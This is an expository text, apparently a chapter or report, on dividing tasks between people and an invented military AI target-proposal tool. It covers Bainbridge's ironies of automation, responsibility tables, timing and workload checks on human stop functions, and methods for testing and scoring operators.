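The best-known account of the tasks that automation leaves to people is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support. Usually they have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

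Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. A practised plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for months may be out of practice, and may be unable to tell whether the plant's odd behaviour comes from a fault or from their own clumsy handling. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal.

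Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone just called in by an alarm hasn't had that time, and must either act on very little information or spend time catching up. A duty officer who looks up only when a box appears would have the same problem. Someone who had watched the road since dawn would know that the trucks in the picture had joined a line of refugees an hour earlier.

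Monitoring may be a worse task for people, even though it looks easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

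Engineers install a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, and then ask a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the person can judge only whether the output looks acceptable.

How far this applies to AI depends on the output. In clear daylight, an officer can look at the video and see a timber lorry without knowing how the software reached its answer, which is a fairly good independent check. If the software instead infers that a launcher is present from radar returns and the pattern of vehicle movements over a month, the officer may have no way to repeat the inference, and approval then adds little scrutiny. For every approval step, a designer should ask what the approver could look at that the software hasn't already interpreted.

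Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Their training should also teach general strategies, because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Dickerson and colleagues give two modern examples. US airport baggage screeners get training trials mixed in with real bags, so that they can still find things they almost never see. Control room operators at the Missile Defense Agency train on a duplicate of their system because they may never use the real controls.

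All this costs money, and Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the largest investment in training, because its operators rarely intervene. A programme cannot save that money by hiring less skilled people to watch. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over. A unit that acquires the target-proposal tool to save analysts' time should therefore expect to spend some of that time searching video without it.

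### Leftover allocation

Bainbridge criticized the practice of automating whatever engineers can automate and leaving the remaining tasks to people, which specialists call leftover allocation. This can happen without anyone choosing it, as when a programme buys software to find vehicles, then software to rank them, then software to forward approvals, and the duty officer is left with whatever tasks those products don't do.

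Some of the duty officer's job appears in no product's specification. When software takes over a task, someone must monitor the software, and each handover between software and person requires coordination. The duty officer has to keep track of which proposals the last shift put on hold, tell the planning staff when a hold ends, answer their questions about a doubtful picture and redraw the search area when the front moves. These duties don't form a coherent role. They draw on different information and arrive at different times, yet they tend to peak together, because a moving front brings new search areas, new proposals and anxious calls from planners within the same few minutes. Automation often lowers the average workload but raises the peaks. Airline crews have the same problem when a controller reroutes them and they must reprogram the autopilot, find new charts and answer the radio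 at once.

Help from a computer can make performance worse. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which this happened because the operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer's answer was extra work.

Research on cockpit automation has since produced five requirements for an allocation that avoids these faults. Each person or machine must be able to do each of their assigned tasks, which is the only requirement Fitts's list covers. They must also be able to do all their tasks together under realistic conditions. The coordination that the allocation creates must be reasonable. The allocation must also fit how the work unfolds over time. For example, if a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while software controls the throttle, each will disturb the other, because pitch and speed affect one another. Finally, someone must decide on the allocation deliberately and early.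 If a programme office discovers a bad allocation after a contractor has built the software and screens, it may find a redesign too expensive, and will tend to write a procedure or add a training course instead.

When commanders give a job to a person, they consider whether that person can do it and can answer for the result. Designers assigning a job to software usually consider only whether it can do the job in expected conditions. Somebody else has to answer for the result, and if designers don't specify who when they allocate the task, that responsibility will usually fall to the operator.

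### From "who does what" to who depends on whom

In 2019 Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed methods of function allocation for highly autonomous technology such as drones, and found that most documented projects had used only one method. They recommended combining four activities: analysing what the operation demands, exploring different ways to divide the work, examining how people and machines depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions, and comparing the options.

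For the target-proposal tool, an analyst would begin with the number of video feeds, the pace of the fighting and the officer's other duties, before considering any software. The analyst would then sketch at least two arrangements: the software searches and the officer checks, or the officer searches and the software flags only what the officer misses. The second arrangement saves less time but keeps the officer practised at searching, and a programme that starts from the software's capabilities may never consider it.

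Matthew Johnson and his colleagues developed coactive design, a way of examining how team members depend on one another. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with four ratings. For each task, the analyst rates whether a team member can do it alone, do it with less than full reliability, do only part of it, or not do it at all. The analyst then rates whether help from each of the other members could improve efficiency, could improve reliability, is essential or is impossible.

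The ratings lead to two design requirements. The software can find launchers, but not with full reliability, and the officer's support could make the search more reliable. The officer can provide that support only by seeing video in which the software found nothing, so the screen has to show some of it. The officer also cannot withdraw an approval alone, because the network must carry the message. If the link fails, nobody can withdraw it, so the design needs a second route, such as a telephone line to the planning staff. An analyst using Fitts's list would have assigned each task to either the officer or the software and missed both requirements. The ratings are still an analyst's opinions, though, and an optimistic analyst will overestimate how reliably the officer can support the software.

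### The target-proposal tool as a table

The table below shows how a programme office might allocate tasks in the original version of the tool, in which the officer approves every proposal. Both the table and the tool are invented.

| Task | Who performs it | Who may stop it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the search area and target types | Duty officer | Commander | Duty officer |
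| Search the video and propose launchers | Software | Duty officer, by switching the tool off | Programme office |
| Find launchers the software missed | Duty officer, if time allows | Nobody | Duty officer |
| Check each proposal against the video | Duty officer | Duty officer, by putting it on hold | Duty officer |
| Approve or reject the proposal | Duty officer | Planning staff, by returning it | Duty officer |
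| Learn whether the road's use has changed | Duty officer, from radio reports | Nobody | Duty officer |
| Carry approvals and withdrawals to the planners | Software and network | Duty officer, while the link works | Nobody named |
| Choose a weapon and order the strike | Planning staff and commander | Commander | Commander |
| Notice that the tool has degraded | Nobody named | Duty officer, by switching the tool off | Duty officer |
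| Retrain and update the software | Contractor | Programme office | Programme office |

The officer is responsible for six of the ten tasks. This is fair for some of them, such as approving a proposal, where the officer has seen the picture and could have refused. The row on degradation is an example of authority-responsibility mismatch. Nobody has the job of noticing degradation and the officer gets no information that would reveal it, yet the officer will have to explain why the tool found nothing for three days. The row on missed launchers has a milder form of the same fault, since a task assigned "if time allows" will often not be done.

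Both rows can be fixed. A technician could run the hourly check with known images and be responsible for the result. A second analyst could watch a random tenth of the raw video, which would also show how many launchers the software misses. The row that names nobody also needs someone responsible for it, presumably whoever runs the network.

A 2022 National Academies committee gave two reasons for keeping people in charge of teams that include AI: people are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and they work better when they are more engaged. Writing the officer's name in the last column of every row is easy and looks like human control, but it can assign responsibility without keeping the officer engaged, because it doesn't give them anything to do.

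### Two checks with numbers

The third column lists who may stop a task. As in the 30-second example, they can do so only if the total time to notice, understand, act and halt is shorter than the time before the effect becomes irreversible.

Suppose a later version of the tool sends its proposals directly to an armed drone, which fires 8 seconds after the software draws a box unless the officer stops it. The officer takes 3 seconds to notice the box, 6 to understand what is in it and 2 to press stop, and the drone takes 1 second to respond. Stopping the drone therefore takes 12 seconds in total, 4 seconds too long to prevent it from firing.

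A better button won't help, because noticing and understanding alone would take 9 seconds and the officer has only 8. The design has to change in some other way. The programme could lengthen the delay to 15 seconds and accept that some launchers will drive off, or it could require approval before firing, so that a slow officer delays the strike instead of missing the chance to prevent it. With the 30-second limit, moving the cancel function to the main screen was enough, so an analyst needs to know which of the two situations applies before paying for new screens.

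It could also move the human decision earlier. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control allows time to think but relies on older information. The researchers recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. For example, a commander might restrict the drone to a stretch of road that civilians are reported to have left, for the next 20 minutes only. That decision depends on the report being accurate.

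Bainbridge concluded that failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the process. For the drone, an automatic response might be an interlock that prevents firing when the software counts people near the vehicle. Whichever remedy the programme chooses, it should delete the officer's name from the third column for as long as the check fails. Leaving it there is inaccurate and, after an accident, points investigators to the wrong person, a danger known from the Patriot air defence system.

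The other check is whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of proposals. They can do so only if the number arriving per hour, multiplied by the time each review takes, is less than the reviewing time available. If 50 proposals arrive in an hour and a proper review takes 90 seconds, the reviews take 4,500 seconds. One officer has 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the job needs 1.25 reviewers.

One officer who reviews every proposal properly falls 10 behind each hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 proposals are waiting, which is two hours' work, and many of the vehicles will have moved. The officer is more likely to speed up. Keeping the queue clear allows 72 seconds for each proposal, 18 fewer than a proper review takes. The officer will probably save that time by skipping whatever seems least necessary, such as watching the video from before the box appeared, and the software's log will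 show only that the officer is keeping up.

Even those figures hold only if the officer does nothing else. If radio calls take 12 minutes of every hour, 2,880 seconds remain and the same work needs almost 1.6 reviewers. Passing the check doesn't guarantee prompt reviews, because proposals come in bunches. At 36 proposals an hour, one reviewer with no other duties would be busy 90% of the time, which passes. But if the proposals arrive at random and each review takes exactly 90 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of nearly seven minutes before a review starts, and a launcher can leave in that time.

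A programme that fails this check can add a second reviewer, which means another salary and some coordination. It can relieve the officer of the radios. It can also raise the confidence score required for the software to make a proposal, which shortens the queue immediately without adding to the budget. The software then misses more launchers, however, and nobody has time for the row of the table that covers them. Ordering shorter reviews is the worst choice, because the review becomes a formality while the allocation still lists the officer as the person who checks.

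### Who can fairly answer for a mistake

The fourth column rests on the moral argument that people can fairly be blamed for an outcome only if they had the information, time and power to change it. Devitt (2023), in a chapter on civilian harm and human-AI teams, argues that people are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could intervene and had real freedom to decide. Poor information excuses them unless they caused the problem themselves. An officer who never received the report about the evacuation therefore has an excuse, unless they missed it because they had muted the radio.

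Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving people moral decisions that they have too little time or information to make, because those people become scapegoats for design faults. Specialists call this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt expects societies to punish operators after an incident out of a desire for accountability, while the people who built and bought the system face little of it.

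The reply is that military responsibility has never depended on controlling each action. Commanders don't aim their soldiers' rifles, but they are held responsible for failing to prevent crimes. Devitt reports Miller's (2020) argument that commanders must take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent and suppress violations of the law of war by their forces, and that a weapon needs whatever human control lets them meet this duty. That may include limits on area and time, a good understanding of the weapon, and closer supervision where there are many civilians, but not necessarily a person who approves every shot.

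This reply is sound, but it justifies holding the commander responsible, not blaming the duty officer. It also relies on the same three conditions, now applied to the commander, who has days to prepare, can refuse to use the drone, and can ask whether an officer is able to stop it. If the programme office knew that an officer needs 12 seconds to stop the drone and has only 8, and didn't tell the commander, then the commander lacked information too, and the responsibility moves to the programme office.

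Responsibility could move in this way until nobody has any, and the number of people involved makes this a real risk. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, points out that a targeting process may occupy hundreds of people for months, and that judging a weapon only by what happens after activation is like blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the hospital is organized. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford's work on civilian deaths that result from rules of engagement, procedures and training, but that armies tend to record as accidents or as the acts of a few bad soldiers. An allocation table gives modest protection against this loss of responsibility, because it puts a name beside each task before anything has gone wrong, when people have less reason to avoid being named.

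There is also a case for keeping some responsibility with the officer. People who expect to answer for their approvals have a reason to check them carefully, and an officer who could always blame the system would have less reason to. This supports making officers answerable for the tasks they can affect, but it doesn't support the row on degradation, because even a careful officer can't see what the screen doesn't display.

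### Moving tasks during a mission

The table is based on a fixed division of tasks, but much recent research allows tasks to move between people and software. Van Diggelen and colleagues want a division that can change with circumstances. In Dickerson and colleagues' review, every work on keeping people involved favoured shifting tasks over a fixed allocation, as a way to manage workload, preserve skills and maintain situation awareness. Most preferred to let the person decide when to shift tasks, but they disagreed about which signals should prompt a shift. The unanimous support for shifting tasks calls for some caution because the review left out research on driving, where drivers and software hand control to each other every day.

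The review describes a method for dividing tasks between a person and a robot who assemble a device together. An algorithm initially divides the tasks. If the person then slows down or makes too many errors, the robot takes on more until the person recovers. This method suits an assembly bench better than a command post, where a duty officer may slow down because the proposals have become difficult, with trucks and launchers mixed together on a crowded road. If the software then decided more of the proposals itself, it would take over when human judgement was most needed.

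Baber and colleagues base the shifts on trust. In their "ladder of trust", each member of a team, human or machine, keeps a score for the others and adjusts it during the mission. The score combines capability (whether a teammate can do the task now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits). If the most capable member has a low score, the task may go to the next most capable one. For example, if the target-proposal tool repeatedly misidentified objects as launchers after dusk, its score could fall until the search went back to the officer.

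The researchers tested the idea in a computer simulation in which four software agents explored a maze. Some agents could collect the red squares, but the same squares were traps for others. The combined trust score rose and fell during the run, as the researchers had assumed it would. This shows that their method of tracking trust works, but it provides little evidence about trust in a command post, because the simulation had no human operators and the researchers assigned the agents' abilities themselves.

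Shifting tasks also complicates the fourth column. Baber and colleagues regard accountability for a failed mission as shared by the whole team of people and machines. But software can't be court-martialled, and a military that must name a responsible person needs a record of who held each task at each moment. Sudden transfers also bring back Bainbridge's problem. Schraagen warns that people who have been out of the loop for a long time may lack the skill to regain control. If the search returns to the officer at dusk, they take over in poor light with a queue of proposals already waiting. An allocation that can change therefore has to pass both numerical checks in every form it can take and during the handovers.

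### What needs operators

Although analysis can show that an arrangement is impossible, it can't show that one works, because the figures it uses are guesses about people. An officer who knows the road might understand a picture in 4 seconds instead of the assumed 6, while one who arrived yesterday might need 15. Some faults also appear only when the work is under way, such as a message that interrupts the officer halfway through a review and forces them to start it again.

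Cheap simulators can provide some evidence before the real screens exist. Dickerson and colleagues describe simplified nuclear control rooms in which people with no plant experience carry out basic procedures, so that researchers can collect plenty of data and compare many allocations. This works for tasks that follow rules or need simple skills. Tests with students could probably give a fair estimate of how long it takes to find a cancel button, but they wouldn't show how an intelligence officer decides that a truck is a launcher, or reproduce the pressure of other duties and a planner on the telephone asking for an answer.

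The review time is the figure to trust least. Officers can change it themselves, and they will when the queue gets long.

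## How operator tests are designed and scored

Testers have to record officers doing a review to learn how long they spend on it, but a recording doesn't show the officers' reasons. Suppose two duty officers each take nine seconds to approve a proposal that misidentifies a timber lorry as a launcher. One never opened the video. The other opened it and had doubts, but approved the proposal because the planning staff usually catch mistakes. Both get the same score, but the first needs a screen that puts the video in front of them, and the second needs to be told that the planning staff have stopped checking the pictures.

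Only an interview would distinguish the two cases. But people can't describe an error they never noticed, and a junior officer may hold back criticism of a tool that the commander likes. Rating scales cost little and let testers compare this year's screen with last year's. However, they record opinions, and people sometimes like a tool that makes them perform worse.

Testers combine behavioural tests, surveys and interviews. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) lists these as the ways to measure the 13 concepts in the 2024 framework. Several of the concepts still need new survey scales, and two of them, emergence and the AI's explanations of its reasoning, have no off-the-shelf measure.

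In September, a second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), advised that testing a team of people and machines takes more than questionnaires about users' opinions. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it probably doesn't cover the target-proposal tool, although it would cover a version that sends proposals straight to an armed drone.

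### Scoring usability and workload

John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and it is still among the most common usability questionnaires. After using a system, a person rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as that the system was easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as that it was needlessly complex.

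To score an odd-numbered statement, the tester subtracts 1 from the answer. For an even-numbered one, the tester subtracts the answer from 5. The tester then adds up the points and multiplies by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100. One officer's answers might look like this:

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
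| Points | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 31, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 77.5. The score is not a percentage, so it doesn't mean that the officer completed 77.5% of the tasks. The average across published studies is about 68, but most of those studies covered websites and commercial software.

Small groups also give imprecise averages. If ten officers' scores have a standard deviation of 15, the 95% margin of error on their average is about 11 points either way. With groups this small, a rise from 68 to 72 after a redesign may be due to chance alone.

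The score also doesn't identify specific faults. A missile-warning console with its test and live buttons side by side could score 80 if nobody pressed the wrong one during the session. The scale mostly covers ease of use, so testers still have to check utility against the list of tasks.

Testers commonly measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on each of six scales. In the original method, the operator also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the scale that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it.

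| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |

The last column adds up to 1,115, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 74. Many testers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, which is 57.5 here. The difference comes largely from physical demand, which gets a sixth of the weight in a plain average although it hardly matters at a desk. Either method is defensible, but switching between them can make a workload problem appear or disappear.

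There is no agreed score above which workload is too high, so the ratings are most useful for comparing conditions. They can also warn of overload before mistakes appear. If two officers both handle 30 proposals an hour without a mistake, but one rates the workload at 35 and the other at 80, the second probably has little capacity left for an emergency. Behaviour is another check, since an officer who takes 20 seconds to answer a radio they normally answer in four is short of attention, whatever rating they give afterwards. The Department of Defense advises testers to measure abnormal as well as normal workload, as far as safety permits.

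### What officers know and what they think they know

Asking officers how well they understood the situation measures their perceived situation awareness. Their actual situation awareness is whether that understanding was correct, and the two can differ because people don't know what they have missed.

The best-known measure of actual awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The tester runs a simulated mission, freezes it at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks the operator what is happening. The tester compares the answers with the simulator's record. For the duty officer, the questions might include how many proposals are on hold (perception), which of them are on the evacuation route (understanding) and which holds will expire in the next five minutes (anticipation).

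Suppose an officer rates their own awareness at 6 out of 7 but answers only 5 of 12 questions correctly: all four on perception, one of four on understanding and none of the four on anticipation. The breakdown is more useful than the total, because an officer who already perceives what is on the display will gain little from brighter boxes. An officer who gave the same answers but rated their awareness at 2 would be in less danger, because someone who feels lost tends to ask for help.

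SAGAT needs a simulator that can be paused and a reliable record of the true situation, so it is poorly suited to live exercises. Blanking the screen also makes it partly a test of memory, whereas at work the officer could look at the screen. Once officers have heard the questions, they may also start memorising the number of holds. An alternative is to leave the screens on, ask the questions over the radio and time the answers. These methods all take staff and money. The Department of Defense wants measures that go beyond self-report, but it advises programmes not to promise them in a test plan unless they provide the resources.

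Testers can measure operators' trust in a system with the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), published in 2020 by researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Operators rate nine statements on a seven-point scale. Four concern how well they understand the system, including its limitations, and five concern how well it performs and whether they feel comfortable relying on it. The tester averages the ratings for each group separately.

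A high TOAST score is desirable only if the system performs well enough to justify it. If one group of officers gives a performance score of 5.8 to a tool that is right 95% of the time, and another group gives the same score to a tool that is right 70% of the time, at least one group's trust is misplaced. The four statements about understanding have the same weakness as a self-rating of awareness, because an officer can sincerely agree that they understand the tool's limits but be wrong about them.

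The tester can examine the officer's mental model of the tool directly. In a knowledge test, the tester might ask whether the confidence score takes account of the weather. In a prediction test, the tester shows the officer 20 new clips, says what each vehicle really is, and asks the officer to predict whether the tool will label it correctly.

Suppose the tool labels 14 of the 20 clips correctly. An officer who thinks the tool never fails will predict 14 outcomes correctly, or 70%, without knowing anything about its limits. The tester should therefore report results for the six failures separately. Two officers might each predict 15 outcomes correctly, one by identifying all 14 successes and one failure, and the other by identifying 10 successes and five failures. The second officer is a little too suspicious of the tool but would be far more useful at dusk.

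### Measuring reliance

Reliance is what operators do with the tool's recommendations, and testers can count it. Suppose the target-proposal tool makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the officer decides on them as follows:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | 88 | 7 |
| Officer rejects | 2 | 3 |

The officer agrees with the tool in 95 of 100 cases, which a programme office could present as evidence of trust. But the officer makes 91 correct decisions, only one more than accepting everything would give. The officer catches only 3 of the tool's 10 errors and wrongly rejects two real launchers.

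A full-time reviewer improved the result by one decision in a hundred. Whether that is worth a salary depends on the consequences of the decisions. The reviewer may have saved three families by stopping three wrong proposals, but may also have allowed two rocket attacks by letting two launchers escape. Both kinds of error count the same in a single accuracy figure, so a tester should report them separately.

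Helmer and colleagues pointed out that a tool with 95% reliability can do worse than one with 90% if people find its mistakes harder to correct. Suppose officers catch one in five of the more reliable tool's errors. Of its 5 errors in 100 proposals, 4 get through. If they catch seven in ten of the less reliable tool's errors, only 3 of its 10 get through. Helmer and colleagues also said that many systems rest on the assumption that a person will fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't test that assumption effectively. Testers also don't often account for people who overrule a machine that was right.

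The table covers only ten errors, and catching 3 of 10 is statistically compatible with a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. To see 60 errors at the natural rate of one in ten, an officer would have to review 600 proposals, which takes 15 hours at 90 seconds each. The tester could plant errors at a higher rate, but an officer who finds that half the proposals are wrong will start to check everything, and the test will then measure more alertness than the officer has on an ordinary night. Spreading the planted errors over several shifts and several officers is slower but gives a more realistic figure.

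The overall rate can also hide poor calibration. If the tool is right 97% of the time at noon and 75% of the time at dusk, and officers accept 95% of its proposals at both times, their reliance is appropriate at noon but far too high at dusk. Testers therefore need to compare reliance with the tool's performance under each condition. They also need some clips in which the tool misses a launcher, because a table of accepted and rejected proposals does not include launchers the tool never proposed.

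### A test of the stop function

The September guidebook's advice depends on the operator's role. For a system with a person in the loop, the Department of Defense wants testers to focus on whether the interface supports an informed decision. Planting errors is a good way to test this. For a system with a person on the loop, testers should find out whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator then responds effectively. This requires testing whether the operator stops the system when necessary.

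System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that the guidebook also covers, is a good way to decide what to measure. Analysts list the ways in which a control action can be unsafe: someone fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or not long enough. The guidebook describes a team that applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the person and the software, and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

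An officer using the target-proposal tool can fail in four ways: not stopping a faulty tool, stopping it too late, switching it back on before anyone has fixed it, or stopping a healthy tool. A test must be able to detect all four.

In the on-the-loop version, proposals go to the strike planners after 30 seconds unless the officer objects. Midway through a simulated shift, the tester introduces a fault that moves every map position 400 metres east, so that vehicles filmed on the road appear in a field on the map. The test measures the time from when the first wrong position reaches the screen until the planning staff's system confirms that it has frozen the queue. Timing only until the officer presses the button to freeze the queue would leave out the network delay, which may be the longest part of the process.

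Twenty officers from different units each work four one-hour sessions. Two have a light load, with ten proposals an hour and no other duties. Two have a heavy load, with 40 proposals, two radios and a planner who keeps telephoning. One session at each load contains the fault and the other doesn't, and the tester varies the order and tells nobody which is which. The fault-free sessions include odd but harmless events, such as a flickering picture, to tempt officers into stopping the tool without good reason. The results, which are invented, might be:

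| Measure | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Faults stopped within 30 seconds | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Median time to a confirmed stop | 18 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Mistaken stops in 20 fault-free hours | 1 | 4 |
| Average workload rating | 31 | 72 |

Combining the two columns would give a success rate of 87.5%, which describes neither condition. The light-load results show that officers can find and work the control, but a quarter of them fail under the heavy load, when proposals are most likely to be wrong and planners are most likely to act on them quickly.

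The table uses medians because some officers never stopped the tool and therefore have no stopping time. Averaging only the officers who succeeded would make the stop function look faster as more officers failed. Mistaken stops also matter, because an officer who shuts the tool off at every minor irregularity would score 20 out of 20 on the first row but leave the road unwatched for much of the night.

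The workload ratings confirm that the heavy load was heavier. Interviews then help explain the five failures. If three of those officers saw the vehicles in the field and assumed the map was out of date, the tool needs a position alarm, and the tester can repeat the sessions with one added. If they knew the tool was faulty but feared a reprimand for stopping it, the remedy is an order from the commander.

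Some extra sessions should include broken equipment. The Department of Defense recommends failure path testing, in which testers create conditions such as a slow network or a crash and check that the system handles them safely. In this case, the link to the planners might fail just as the officer presses stop. If the screen shows "stopped" anyway, the officer will turn to something else while proposals keep going forward.

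### What a run of successes proves

Twenty successes out of twenty under a light load look like a perfect result. But if the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a stop function works in all 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14%. A function that fails one time in seven would still pass all 20 trials almost 5% of the time. To get the bound below 5%, the tester needs 59 trials without a failure, or 93 trials if there is one failure. A bound of 1% requires 299 trials without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

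Helmer and colleagues estimated that testers might at best get tens of participants for most systems, while AI models typically go through huge numbers of test cases. They also judged that there is not yet a validated way to get round this shortage by simulating the operators. A programme can therefore hope to show only that officers fail to stop the tool less than about one time in ten or twenty. If the mission needs a failure rate of one in a thousand, no feasible test of officers will establish it, and the design needs an automatic safeguard that engineers can test thousands of times.

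The formula assumes that the 59 trials are independent, so a few crews cannot make up the number by repeating the trial. A crew whose instructor happened to demonstrate the stop button will probably succeed every time, and its tenth success adds very little evidence to the first. Crews also learn during the test, and by the third fault they expect a fourth.

Suppose the 20 clean trials came from four crews who did five each. If crews varied no more than chance would suggest, the upper bound would still be 14%. If some crews could always stop the tool and others never could, the test would give only four observations, and the upper bound on the share of crews who can't stop it would be 53%. Actual crews fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per crew and r is how alike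 a crew's results are, from 0 to 1. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 20 trials count as fewer than seven independent trials, and the upper bound is about 36%.

Repeated trials are still useful for measuring how quickly a crew improves, or whether it slows down at the end of a shift. To estimate how often officers in general will fail, a tester should spend the money on more crews rather than more trials per crew. This is why the 20 officers in the example come from different units. The tester should also report each officer's first fault separately, because it is the only one that surprised the officer.

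### Choosing crews and giving them room

The Department of Defense advises testers to assess training on representative personnel, and expressly rules out engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews. Programmes are tempted to use the people who know the system best, because they are nearby and the demonstration goes well. For the duty officer's post, a representative group would include people a month out of training, people on their fourth night shift, and at least some who didn't want the tool.

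Keeping operators fresh for the final test conflicts with involving them throughout development. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) concluded that AI needs far closer and more continuous work between designers, testers and operators than traditional testing did. But operators who have spent a year helping to design a screen know it too well to represent other operators. A specialised unit may have only 40 qualified officers, and a programme that consults all of them early will have nobody fresh for the final test, so it would be wise to set some aside at the start.

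Early sessions need few people because their purpose is to find faults. If a badly labelled button confuses one officer in three, the chance that it confuses at least one of five is 87%. Five officers have only a 10% chance of revealing a problem that affects one person in fifty, so a week without problems in the laboratory proves little about rare mistakes. The designer can fix a confusing label the same afternoon and try again the next day. Because the screen changes between sessions, the tester can't combine the results into a success rate.

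The February guidebook recommends examining usability piece by piece in developmental testing and across all the connected systems in operational testing. Before operational testing begins, officials hold a readiness review, for which they can expect to need evidence that operational personnel can recognize and promptly stop unintended behaviour and completely understand how the unit intends to use the system. A programme should therefore run its first full test of stopping the system before that review, while the contractor can still move a button cheaply, and repeat it in operational testing with the real network, real planners and software that stays unchanged throughout.

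Scripted trials can only include faults that somebody anticipated. In free play, the tester gives the crew a mission and an opponent and lets both sides act as they choose. The opponent might park timber lorries beside real launchers, or the officers might start clearing proposals in batches to save time. The Department of Defense recommends that programmes fund free play and follow up any emergent behaviour it reveals.

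Free play yields poor statistics because no two runs are the same and a dangerous situation may come up only once. A tester who sees officers approving proposals in batches can't tell from free play how common this is, but can write a script that recreates the situation and test 20 other officers with it.

### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the system that the crew used. Each retrained version can perform differently, so the National Academies committee called for regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse.

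A better average can conceal new errors, but engineers can find them by comparing versions. Suppose they run the old and new versions of the target-proposal tool on the same 1,000 stored clips:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 45 | 55 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%, so the engineers will want to release the new version, and they probably should. But the 20 clips in the top right corner are cases where officers have learned to rely on the tool. This comparison takes an afternoon and needs no officers. The tester can use it to choose which clips to plant in the next operator test, and the unit can use it to decide what to put in the notice that goes out with the update.

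The prediction test and the planted errors need to be repeated after each retraining because their results depend on where the tool fails. Earlier results on finding the stop button should still hold if the screen is the same. The Department of Defense suggests that planners mark each test activity as a single event, a repeated one or a nearly continuous one. Reliance can be measured continuously because the log already records what officers accept. If the acceptance rate rises from 88% to 97% over three months with no change in the software, the officers' behavior has changed.

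The guidebook allows for this too, advising programmes to consider evaluating the people as well as the software after fielding. It also recommends setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. A threshold set in advance is much harder to dispute than a tester's unease. Helmer and colleagues add that testing must be repeated when the setting changes, if necessary quickly and in the theatre of operations. A tool that worked in a desert may need new trials in a forest even if the model has not changed.

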